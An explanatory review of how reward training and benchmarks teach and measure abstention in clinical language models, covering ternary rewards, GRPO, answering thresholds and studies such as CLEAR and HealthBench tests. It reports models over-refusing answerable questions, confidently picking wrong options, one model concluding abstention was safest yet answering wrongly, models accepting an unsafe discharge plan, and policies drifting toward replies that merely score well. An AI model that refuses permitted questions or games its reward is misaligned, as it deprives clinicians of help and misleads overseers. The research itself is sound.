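# Training clinical language models to abstain: how rewards teach a model when to answer and when to decline

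## What is abstention in a clinical language model?

A clinical language model is a large language model used in medicine, for example to answer patients' questions, suggest diagnoses or draft notes. These models generate an answer to almost any prompt, including those they have no good basis for answering. A model abstains when it declines to give the answer asked for, whatever else it says. Developers can add a separate filter that holds back doubtful answers, or they can train the model itself to choose between answering and declining. Reward training takes the latter approach. A scoring rule or a second model scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

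Suppose a junior doctor asks for the treatment dose of enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant, for a 78-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a clot in a leg vein. The question leaves out her kidney function. The kidneys clear enoxaparin, and one standard regimen, 1 mg per kg twice a day, drops to once a day in severe kidney impairment. A model could reply in at least five ways:

- a confident answer: 60 mg every 12 hours;
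- "I don't know";
- a request for the missing fact: what is her creatinine clearance?
- a referral: the ward pharmacist or a senior doctor should set this dose;
- an answer without the unsupported part: the drug goes under the skin, weight sets the size of each dose and kidney function sets the interval, but no dose follows until someone supplies the kidney result.

The confident answer gives the right dose if her kidneys work, but twice the proper daily amount if they are failing. The other replies abstain on the dose, although the last one still tells the doctor something useful. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. It treats abstention as a spectrum and uses "partial abstention" for replies that mix answering and declining. It excludes replies that ignore or reframe the question,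 which it counts as failures to follow instructions, so a general lecture on leg clots would not qualify.

Other papers use broader criteria. A free-text reply meets the criterion in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) if it acknowledges that important information is missing, expresses appropriate uncertainty or asks a clarifying question, as long as it does not give a confident, definitive answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) also counts replies that point out a false premise. Under such criteria, "probably 60 mg every 12 hours, but check her kidneys first" might count as cautious, even though it states a dose that someone may give. Abstention rates from two studies are comparable only if both would classify that reply the same way.

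Asking for information and referring to a clinician should be treated separately, even though both withhold the dose. If the creatinine result is already in the laboratory system, requesting it takes a minute and leads to an answer, while a referral takes up a colleague's time with a question that one number would have settled. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three current models on 50 synthetic patient cases, each shown with 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician, and were not told how much evidence remained hidden. When all the evidence was shown, a Qwen model still asked for more in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for a Gemini model and 2% for a GPT model. A single count of abstentions would have combined these futile requests with deferrals. Yang and Wu had no labels for the right action in each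 case, and the three models ran under different settings, so the figures describe the models' behavior without measuring how good their choices were.

The wording of the option to decline changes how often models choose it. *CLEAR* (2026) compares three versions in medical questions where the correct answer is missing: a flat rejection of the listed answers, an admission of not knowing, and a request for help. With any of the three, the model avoids committing to a wrong answer. Models chose the flat rejection most often, followed by "I don't know" (25%) and the request for help (20%). Yet a request for help is often the reply a clinician would most want.

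During training, a reward can only reinforce the kinds of abstention that its check recognises. Many experiments check only for the phrase "I don't know", so they teach the least informative cautious reply. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a richer scheme for questions that lack necessary information. The model earns 0.3 points for the phrase alone and another 0.7 if it then correctly identifies what is missing.

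### Uncertainty and safety

*When silence is safer*, a review of research on abstention in healthcare, distinguishes uncertainty-driven abstention, in which a model withholds a response because its confidence is low, from safety-driven abstention, in which it declines to provide information that could lead to harm. The enoxaparin question is an example of the first. A request for instructions on stitching a deep cut at home is an example of the second, because the model may be able to describe the procedure correctly, but the reader could be harmed by attempting it. The two kinds also need different scoring, since an answer key can show whether a diagnosis was correct, but someone has to judge whether a correct answer was appropriate to give. What follows is mainly about uncertainty-driven abstention.

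Uncertainty has more than one source. Wen and colleagues describe the decision to abstain with three quantities, each between 0 and 1: a(x), the degree to which anyone could answer the query x; c(x, y), the model's confidence in its draft reply y; and h, how well the query and reply agree with human values. The system abstains fully if any of these is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. Otherwise, a rule chosen by the designer combines them. For the enoxaparin question, c may well be high, since the standard dose appears in many texts, while a is low because the question omits a fact that the dose depends on. A system that relied only on its confidence would answer. Wen and colleagues argue that, in general, confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is answerable.

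Most existing methods for healthcare leave the language model unchanged and rely on auxiliary tools to decide when to abstain. The review calls these methods extrinsic. Of the 28 entries in its table of studies, 20 use an extrinsic mechanism, five only evaluate existing models and three train the language model itself. Extrinsic mechanisms include an extra "I don't know" option in the prompt, sampling the same question repeatedly and blocking answers that disagree, a small screening model that rejects unsuitable prompts, and a classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen model. A practical advantage of such tools is that a hospital can adjust a threshold without retraining anything.

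The three studies that trained a model all concerned safety. One fine-tuned models on medical safety data, another examined an attack that plants biased refusals, and the third examined how prompt templates preserve safety behaviour after further training. By this count, none of the 28 studies trained a model to abstain because it was unsure. Most experiments that do this come from general machine learning, where medical exam questions are one test alongside mathematics and logic puzzles, which limits what the experiments can show about a ward or clinic.

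### How a reward trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The older way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning, which makes example replies supplied by developers more likely. Researchers have used it to teach abstention by replacing a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" in the training data. Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which this approach made models refuse questions they should have answered.

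Reward training uses the policy's own replies. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes the training loop for a policy that may abstain. The program draws a batch of questions and adds to each an instruction that permits "I don't know". The policy generates replies, and the program extracts the final answer from each and computes a reward. An update to the model's weights then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring replies less likely, and the loop repeats with a new batch. Nobody has to mark in advance which questions the policy should decline. If the policy gets most questions of some type wrong, and the penalty for wrong answers is large enough, declining those questions scores better and becomes more common.

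The reward can come from people's judgements or from a fixed check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer, and its scores are used to train the policy. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as a program that compares the chosen letter with the answer key. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that neither method, as usually practised, teaches a model when to abstain. Raters may find an abstention unhelpful. The usual verifiable reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". A ternary reward fixes this by giving separate values to right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. These values determine the answering threshold, which is the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected reward than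 abstaining.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in many of these experiments, samples several replies to the same question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and added an "I don't know" option. The model produced eight replies per question. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1. The researchers varied the reward for abstaining, which was −0.25 in one setting.

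If the policy gives seven wrong replies and one abstention to a question, the average reward is −0.91. The abstention's reward is 0.66 above that average, so training makes abstaining on this question more likely. If the policy instead gives five right replies, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average is 0.34. The abstention earns the same reward as before, but it is now 0.59 below the average, so training makes abstaining less likely. Standard GRPO also divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes their size but not their signs. If all eight replies earn the same reward, the question contributes nothing to the update.

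Training runs show this dependence on the group. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that with a ternary reward, abstention became less common during training in groups that also contained a correct answer. With a binary reward, which scores abstentions and wrong answers the same, abstention quickly fell to almost zero.

A policy trained only to maximise reward can drift far from the model it started as, losing general ability or finding odd replies that happen to score well. To limit this drift, developers usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two assign identical probabilities to every reply. The training objective becomes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. *Abstention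 as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls this term an anchor, and its title indicates that the anchor can fail.

No reward can strengthen a reply that the policy never produces. When Jha and colleagues moved from exam questions to open-ended mathematics problems, their smaller model, with two billion parameters, chose "I don't know" on 0.03% of problems before training and on none afterwards. They attributed this to too few abstentions for the algorithm to learn from. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand gave the policy some abstentions to reinforce, but reduced the number of correct answers. Finer comparisons call for caution because the study was small. The larger model had four billion parameters, and the test set held about 100 questions, so a share near 50% has a sampling error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

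### Coverage, wrong-answer rate and conditional accuracy

Three rates describe how a model behaves when it can abstain. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly, answers 15 wrongly and abstains on 25. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 75%. Its wrong-answer rate, wrong answers as a share of all questions, is 15%. Its conditional accuracy, correct answers as a share of the questions it answered, is 60 out of 75, or 80%. Wen and colleagues call conditional accuracy "reliable accuracy", and Jha and colleagues call it "adjusted accuracy".

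Any one of these figures can mislead by itself. A second model that answers only ten of the 100 questions and gets nine right has a conditional accuracy of 90% and a wrong-answer rate of 1%. Both are better than the first model's, but the second model is of little use because it leaves 90 questions unanswered. A model that always abstains has a wrong-answer rate of zero, and its conditional accuracy is undefined because it answers nothing.

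Yang and Wu's results show why a single rate is not enough to describe abstention. They tested the Qwen model on the same 200 records (50 cases, each at four levels of evidence) under two sets of rules. When the model could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones and abstained 63 times, for a coverage of 68.5%, a wrong-answer rate of 16% and a conditional accuracy of 77%. When it could also ask for one more item before diagnosing or deferring, coverage fell by 14.5 points to 54%. The wrong-answer rate fell by only one point, a difference well within chance, and conditional accuracy works out to about 72%. Nearly all of the lost coverage was correct diagnoses, so the model answered less often without becoming more reliable when it did answer.

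None of the three rates measures whether an abstention was justified. In the example, the model might have got all 25 of the questions it declined wrong, or it might have been able to answer them all correctly and safely. Declining questions of the second kind is over-refusal. To detect it, a tester needs to know what the model would have answered, or to have labelled beforehand which questions deserve an answer.

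## How is abstention tested on medical questions, and how do current models do?

A labelled test mixes questions that a competent reader could answer with questions that the model should decline because a decisive fact or the right option is missing. The tester counts how often the model declines each kind. Several measures combine these counts, and different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

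### Scoring answers and abstentions together

Abstention precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were on questions it should have declined. Abstention recall is the share of all questions the model should have declined that it did decline.

- precision = justified abstentions ÷ all abstentions
- recall = justified abstentions ÷ all questions that call for abstention

A hypothetical test has 100 questions, of which 80 are answerable and 20 lack a fact needed to answer them. Any answer to one of those 20 counts as wrong. Model A answers freely, while model B abstains more often.

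| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 66 | 46 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 6 |
| Abstentions on the 20 unanswerable questions | 8 | 16 |
| Abstentions on the 80 answerable questions | 6 | 32 |
| Coverage | 86% | 52% |
| Abstention precision | 57% | 33% |
| Abstention recall | 40% | 80% |
| Penalised score, λ = 1 | 46 | 40 |
| Penalised score, λ = 5 | −34 | 16 |
| Reliability score, c = 1 | 54 | 56 |
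| Reliability score, c = 5 | −26 | 32 |

Model B declines twice as many unanswerable questions as A, but it also declines 32 that the testers considered answerable. Its precision of 33% may understate how often it was right to abstain. If B would have got ten of those 32 wrong, declining them prevented ten errors, and counting them as justified raises its precision to 54%. A tester can check how many B would have got wrong by asking the 32 questions again without the option to abstain.

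A model can reach high recall by declining often. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark that covers several domains, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B had a productive-abstention rate of 94% with one prompt format, but its unnecessary-abstention rate was 69%. Its overall reliability fell to 0.31, from 0.38 with the standard prompt. Qwen3.5 had a reliability of 0.72 on commonsense questions and 0.25 on medical ones. Reliability combines correct answers with correct abstentions, so the medical score doesn't show whether the model lacked medical knowledge or answered when it should have declined.

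The penalised score is the number of right answers minus λ times the number of wrong answers, usually divided by the number of questions, where λ is the points lost for each wrong answer. In the table, A leads B by 46 to 40 when λ is 1, but B leads by 16 to −34 when λ is 5. They tie when λ is about 1.4, because A gives 20 more right answers than B and 14 more wrong ones. When λ is 5, A also does worse than a model that declines every question, which scores 0.

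The ranking of real models also depends on the penalty for errors. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 short factual questions to 36 models and told them to answer only when confident. Health is one of the six domains. Their index is the penalised score with λ set to 1, on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right and Claude 4.1 Opus got 36%. But GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of those it did not get right), while Claude's index of 4.8 implies wrong answers to about 31%. GPT-5 therefore ranks higher when errors carry no penalty, but its index is roughly −10, compared with Claude's 5. On these rounded figures, the order reverses at a λ of about 0.16.

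Jackson and colleagues point out that a model could have ranked fourth on the index by declining all 6,000 questions, because that would have scored zero and only three models scored higher. In practice, even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of them.

The EHRSQL 2024 shared task, a competition in turning questions about hospital records into database queries, used a reliability score that also rewards justified abstentions. A model earns 1 point for a correct query or for abstaining on a question the database cannot answer. It earns 0 for abstaining on an answerable question, and loses c points for a wrong query or any query for an unanswerable question. With c at 1, model B beats model A by 56 to 54, although A wins on the penalised score with the same penalty per error. B's extra points come from its 16 justified abstentions. Rewarding abstentions also makes the score depend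 on the share of unanswerable questions. A model that always abstains scores 20 on this test, and would score 50 if half the questions were unanswerable.

These measures apply when the model's abstentions are already fixed. If the model instead gives a confidence score with every answer, a tester can try every possible cut-off for abstaining. The tester sorts the n answers from most to least confident, keeps the first k, and computes the risk, which is the share of those k that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage (k ÷ n) gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under this curve, often written AURC, is the average risk over all values of k, and lower is better.

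Suppose a model answers five questions and gets its third and fifth most confident answers wrong. As answers are added from most to least confident, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the area is about 0.20. If the two errors had been the two least confident answers, the area would be 0.13, even though the model still got three answers right. The curve measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but not whether the model withholds any answers, since somebody still has to choose a cut-off. The area also averages over levels of coverage that no clinic would accept. A model that can only say "I don't know", without giving a confidence, yields a single point on the graph.

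### Exam questions without the right option

Most medical tests of abstention use multiple-choice exam questions with the correct answer removed and a way to decline added. The remaining answers should all be wrong, so a program can score thousands of replies without a clinician.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MedQAbstain by removing the correct answer from standard medical questions and adding the option "I abstain". They presented the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. They also varied the complexity of the wrong options and the type of input, and asked the models how confident they were. The models rarely abstained in any setting, even when the researchers hid the question. A habit of picking an option whenever a list appears would explain that last result better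 than misplaced trust in medical knowledge, because the models had no question to apply the knowledge to.

*CLEAR* tests how far this habit depends on the options. It covers GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions come from MedMCQA, from MedQA (a set based on the US medical licensing exam) and from difficult real cases in the medical journal JAMA. In one version, the correct answer appears with one, two or three wrong options, and in the other, an option to decline replaces the correct answer.

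On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o 30% of the time. Otherwise they chose a wrong answer. Random guessing would give 25%, and all four Gemma-3 models scored below that. Adding wrong options lowered abstention more than accuracy. For GPT-5.2, abstention fell three to four times as fast as accuracy with each added option. GPT-5.2 also declined half as often when the option read "I don't know" instead of "None of the above". Asking the models to reason step by step raised abstention by an average of 8.5 points on MedMCQA and 2.4 points on the JAMA cases.

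*CLEAR* calls the gap between accuracy and abstention the "humility deficit" and reports that it widens as models get larger. Some of this widening may occur simply because larger models answer more questions correctly, which increases the gap even if their abstention rate stays the same. The comparison also cannot detect over-refusal, because the option to decline appears only when the correct answer has been removed. A model that chose "None of the above" whenever it appeared would get a perfect abstention rate without losing any accuracy.

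Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, avoid this problem by mixing the two kinds of question. Their MedQA test shuffles 250 intact questions with 250 that have lost the correct option, and models may abstain on any of them. Between November 2025 and April 2026, they tested five models, the newest being GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have since released newer ones. On the altered questions, the share of wrong options picked ranged from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.4 at 64%. A second test, built the same way from African medical school exam questions, gave nearly the same figures. Accuracy on the intact questions remained high, so the usual exam score would not have revealed these errors.

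When the correct option is removed from a multiple-choice question, a model may pick a wrong one because it couldn't answer the original question, or it may pick one even though it could. To separate these cases, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ask each original question several times and keep only those the model gets right every time. They then remove the correct option and count how often the model picks one of the others.

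Most of the questions are mathematical and originally had ten options each. GPT-5 answered 98% of the originals correctly. When the correct option was removed from questions it had solved every time, it still chose an invalid option in 10% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 19% and GPT-4.1-nano in 45%. On a smaller set of four-option questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option in 42% of cases, compared with 13% in mathematics. The two sets differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but mathematics offers a check that diagnosis often lacks. A model that calculates an answer of 12 can see that 12 is not listed, while a model given four possible diagnoses can nearly always find one that fits best.

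The medical versions have a flaw. Many exam questions ask for the most appropriate drug or the most likely diagnosis, so once that option is removed, the next-best option may be a reasonable choice that the scoring counts as an error. Kim and Jung removed 60 of the 400 questions in their mixed-subject set because a remaining option might still be valid. Handler and colleagues describe no such filter, so they probably counted some defensible answers as errors. If the same share of their altered questions were open to dispute, about 38 of 250 would be affected, too few to account for error rates of 55 to 81%.

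A larger objection is that deleting an option does not make a medical question unanswerable. The patient's age, symptoms and test results are still there, and a model asked the same question without a list could name the diagnosis. Patients do not come with a list of options, but the design does resemble some clinical tasks. A doctor may ask which of three diagnoses fits best when the true one is a fourth, or software may offer a fixed menu of drugs that omits the right one. The results are a direct warning for those tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about how models behave when a patient leaves out a symptom.

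### Questions with a missing fact

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, come closer to that patient by deleting information from the question itself. They used questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. GPT-4.1-mini identified the details needed to reach the correct answer, and the researchers removed them. They then tested the original and shortened versions of every question, each with and without an option to abstain, to separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of offering that option.

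They recorded how often each model abstained, and also how uncertain it was, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The method turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers, and the size of the set measures uncertainty. It works in four steps:

1. Set aside part of the questions for calibration. Machcha and colleagues used 30%.
2. On each of these, record a score for the correct answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer, so a high score means the model found the truth unlikely.
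3. Find the threshold below which 90% of these scores fall.
4. For each new question, keep every option whose own score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, an option stays in the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 15%. If the four options have probabilities of 70, 18, 8 and 4%, the first two stay and the set size is 2. If the probabilities are 93, 4, 2 and 1%, only the first stays. The second version of the score adds up the probabilities of all options at least as likely as the one being scored, so the ranking of the options matters too. In the first example, the second option scores 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88.

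Averaged over many questions, the sets contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, provided that the new questions resemble the calibration questions. The chance for a particular set may be lower, and the guarantee does not apply if a hospital's questions differ from the exam's. The method also needs the model's probabilities. OpenAI does not release these for its reasoning models, so Machcha and colleagues had to exclude those models from their comparison of reasoning modes.

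Larger sets were associated with lower accuracy and more abstention, which suggests that set size could help decide when a model should decline. Removing the crucial facts changed the models' behaviour only a little. Adding an option to abstain raised uncertainty and abstention far more, with some exceptions such as GPT-4.1. Neither using larger models nor including worked examples in the prompt reliably improved results.

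The abstention option may by itself account for part of the increase in set size, because it takes some probability from the answers and can enter the set as an extra member. The models may have responded weakly to missing facts because they failed to notice the gaps, or because the shortened questions still contained enough clues to answer. Another language model chose what to cut, so a physician would have to review the shortened questions to tell which explanation is right. Still, the abstention rates show that offering the option strongly influences the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

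### What instructions and stated penalties change

The wording of the instruction that accompanies the abstention option has a similar influence. Kim and Jung compared three wordings on questions that each model had solved every time. The first stated only the points for right answers, invalid choices and abstentions. The second also told the model to abstain when uncertain, and the third also told it to abstain if no listed option was valid. Gemini-3.0-Flash chose invalid options in 31% of cases with the first wording and 9% with the third. The second wording made little difference to most models, though GPT-4.1-mini's rate of invalid choices rose from 41% to 48%. This may be because a model that has solved a problem correctly is not uncertain about its answer, even when that answer is missing from the list.

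Handler and colleagues tested a general warning, which is more realistic than a specific one because in practice nobody can warn a model about the particular defect in the next question. They told the models to abstain unless highly confident that an option was clearly correct, and added that withholding judgement is always safer than guessing. Across the five models, the average rate of wrong picks on altered questions fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3's rate fell most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it also answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. For the other four, accuracy on intact questions fell by only one percentage point on average. Even with the warning, Claude Opus 4.7 picked a wrong option on 65% of altered questions.

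Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models the 1,273 questions of the MedQA test set, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The prompt stated the penalty and asked for the answer that would maximise the expected reward. A further run mentioned no penalty. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

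No model chose "I don't know" in any of about 70,000 replies, under any condition, although 6 to 36% of answers were wrong, depending on the model. The best model, with 6% wrong, averages 0.94 − 5 × 0.06 = 0.64 points per question at a penalty of 5, so the paper's caption cannot be right that all models score below zero from that penalty upwards. At a penalty of 25, even this model averages −0.56 and would do better by declining every question. For the model with 36% wrong, declining every question is better once the penalty exceeds about 1.8.

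The same models did abstain more under penalties on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they found much harder. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100, and the rate for DeepSeek's chat model rose from 2% to 11%. One explanation is that medical exam questions look familiar enough for a model to treat its answer as safe. MedQA has been public for years, and models may have seen many of its questions in training. A transcript from the mathematics part of the study suggests another explanation, that a model can identify a reason to abstain and fail to act on it. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a problem was ambiguous and that, given the five-point penalty, "I don't know" was the safest reply, but it then gave a wrong number.

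Kim and Jung found much the same with newer models. Changing the stated penalty from half a point to two points moved GPT-5-mini's rate of invalid choices by less than one percentage point. Their altered questions had no right option, so abstaining was best at all of these penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because their questions were answerable and the best policy depended on the penalty. But it shows only that these models did not adjust when the prompt stated the penalties, and leaves open whether training with the same penalties would change them.

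### Open-ended questions

When people consult a model about their health, most type a question and get several paragraphs back, with no multiple-choice options. Handler and colleagues also tested this kind of exchange, using 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for scoring replies in HealthBench, and some developers also use such criteria as a source of rewards. The researchers grouped the questions by what a good reply should do and added 191 queries that physicians had written to elicit unsafe advice. A second model judged whether each reply committed to an answer too early, which the study calls premature closure.

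The table compares the share of premature replies in three of the tests with an ordinary prompt and with a safety prompt. In the open-ended tests, the safety prompt told the model to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies and to say clearly when it lacked information.

| Model | MedQA, right option removed | HealthBench selection | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
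| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked last of the five models on the exam questions and first on the adversarial queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on the exam questions and fourth on HealthBench. The comparison covers only five models, but it is reason enough not to choose a model for a patient-facing service by how often it abstains on exam questions.

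On HealthBench, the rate of premature replies varied widely by type of question. It ranged from 5 to 36% on questions that lacked important context and showed signs of a possible emergency. On questions that lacked context but looked harmless, it ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1. The models seem to react much more readily to alarming symptoms than to missing information. On questions with enough context, they asked for clarification or escalated in only 3.5% of cases, with or without the safety prompt, so the prompt's gains did not come from declining everything.

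The high figures for harmless-looking questions depend on a strict definition, which counted a reply as premature if it answered directly without asking for clarification. When one patient described recurring hand tremors with little other detail, Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care. The reply earned 8% of the available points, although many readers would find it sensible. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets that includes medical questions, can count a reply as an abstention if it communicates uncertainty or caveats. A cautious list of possibilities could therefore be an abstention under that definition and a premature answer under the stricter one.

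The failures in the adversarial cases are less debatable. In one case, a five-year-old had three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, fever, and examination findings that strongly suggested appendicitis. The task was to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics and a check-up the next morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the discharge plan under both prompts. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but still committed to the plan, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The query contained all the facts needed to object, so this was a failure of safety-driven abstention, which could happen even if a model were perfectly calibrated about the diagnosis.

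Free-text replies also need a judge, which multiple-choice answers do not. Handler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges and reported GPT-5.4's verdicts as the main results. This meant GPT-5.4 graded its own replies, and it scored best on HealthBench but not on the adversarial queries. The two judges agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.685 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with physicians, since the models may share blind spots.

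Model graders may also fail to abstain when they should. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) let physicians and model graders abstain when they could not judge an answer with confidence. Physicians abstained more often as the questions became harder, but the two model graders that agreed most with the physicians never abstained. Their mistakes therefore looked like their other verdicts, and nothing flagged the doubtful cases for a human to review. A test of abstention that relies on such a grader may be least reliable on difficult questions, where abstention matters most.

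Even the open-ended tests cover only part of what a clinic would need to know. *When silence is safer*, a review, reports that few benchmarks deal with abstention in real medical situations, and that models perform worse there than in other domains. It proposes an evaluation framework with a proof-of-concept implementation and a taxonomy of how models refuse. The framework groups scenarios by the reason for abstaining. In the studies reviewed, these reasons include low confidence, incomplete information, false or ambiguous premises, questions outside healthcare, and harmful or adversarial requests. Deleting an exam option tests none of these directly. Grouping scenarios by reason would let a tester see, for example, that a model abstains when a question has a false premise but answers when a necessary kidney result is missing. The implementation is a template for such a test, and does not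 yet provide evidence of how models would do on it.

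## What should a reward pay for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer?

Under the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability q of being correct scores q on average, while abstaining scores 0. A random pick from four options averages 0.25. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best reply under right-or-wrong marking, however unsure the test-taker is. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who teaches a model to abstain instead of guessing can therefore expect its scores on those nine to fall.

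### The answering threshold

Abstaining becomes worthwhile only if it earns more than a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns c, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer loses w. Answering earns qc − (1 − q)w on average, so it beats abstaining when

q > (a + w) ÷ (c + w).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. It measures how far the reward for abstaining is above the reward for a wrong answer, as a percentage of the gap between the rewards for wrong and right answers. If the reward for abstaining is no higher than for a wrong answer, as under the usual reward, the threshold is 0. If it is as high as for a right answer, the threshold is 100% and answering can never increase the policy's expected reward.

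Experiments use two main forms of this reward. Mohamadi and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ). Jha and colleagues fix right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and vary the reward for abstaining, r, which sets the threshold at (1 + r)/2. The two forms are equivalent when λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r). With λ at 5, for example, dividing all three rewards by 3 and adding 2/3 turns 1, 0 and −5 into 1, 0.67 and −1, without changing whether answering or abstaining earns more.

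| Answering threshold | λ, with rewards 1, 0, −λ | r, with rewards 1, r, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| 37.5% | 0.6 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 65% | 1.86 | 0.3 |
| 66.7% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 83.3% | 5 | 0.67 |
| 90.9% | 10 | 0.82 |

The first row matters for medical exam questions because 25% is also the chance of guessing right among four options. A policy can always do that well by picking at random, so when r is −0.5, abstaining never earns a higher average reward than guessing. Neither of Jha and colleagues' models ever abstained when trained directly with that reward. On an open-ended question, a blind guess is almost never right, so even a small penalty can make abstaining worthwhile.

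The rule is much older than language models. Mohamadi and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by Chow on pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, such a system should classify only when its best guess has a probability above 1 − d. This is the threshold formula with rewards of 0 for a right answer, −d for no answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Jha and colleagues credit the ternary reward for question answering to Godin and colleagues (2019), whose work predates today's instruction-following models. Some exams apply the same principle, and Kalai and colleagues mention India's NEET, which selects medical students, and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, deducting a third of a mark per error gives a blind guess an expected score of zero.

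The threshold applies to each question separately, so a policy with a 50% threshold should answer whether it is 55% or 99% likely to be right. Its conditional accuracy should therefore end up well above 50%. High conditional accuracy does not prove that a model applies its threshold, because a model that answers every question and gets 93% right meets any accuracy target up to 93% without using a threshold. The derivation assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average reward and that the policy can identify the questions it is likely to get right, but trained models only approximate both conditions.

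Most reward functions must also handle replies that the checking program cannot read, for instance because the model ran out of space before giving an answer. On medical questions, Mohamadi and colleagues deducted 1.5λ for these and λ for a readable wrong answer. This raises the threshold for answering if attempts at an answer are more likely than abstentions to be unreadable. If λ is 5 and 10% of attempts but no abstentions are unreadable, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of a readable, correct answer exceeds 87.5%, instead of 83.3%.

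### When declining has a cost

A reward of 0 for abstaining doesn't account for the time hospital staff must then spend getting the answer elsewhere. Suppose a nurse asks a model whether two intravenous drugs can run through the same line. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining earns 0, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

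When the model declines, however, the nurse phones the ward pharmacist, so abstaining is worth as much as the call. If the pharmacist answers at once and is right 95% of the time, the call is worth 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points. The threshold for answering then rises to (0.5 + 9)/10 = 95%, so the model should answer only if it is more likely than the pharmacist to be right.

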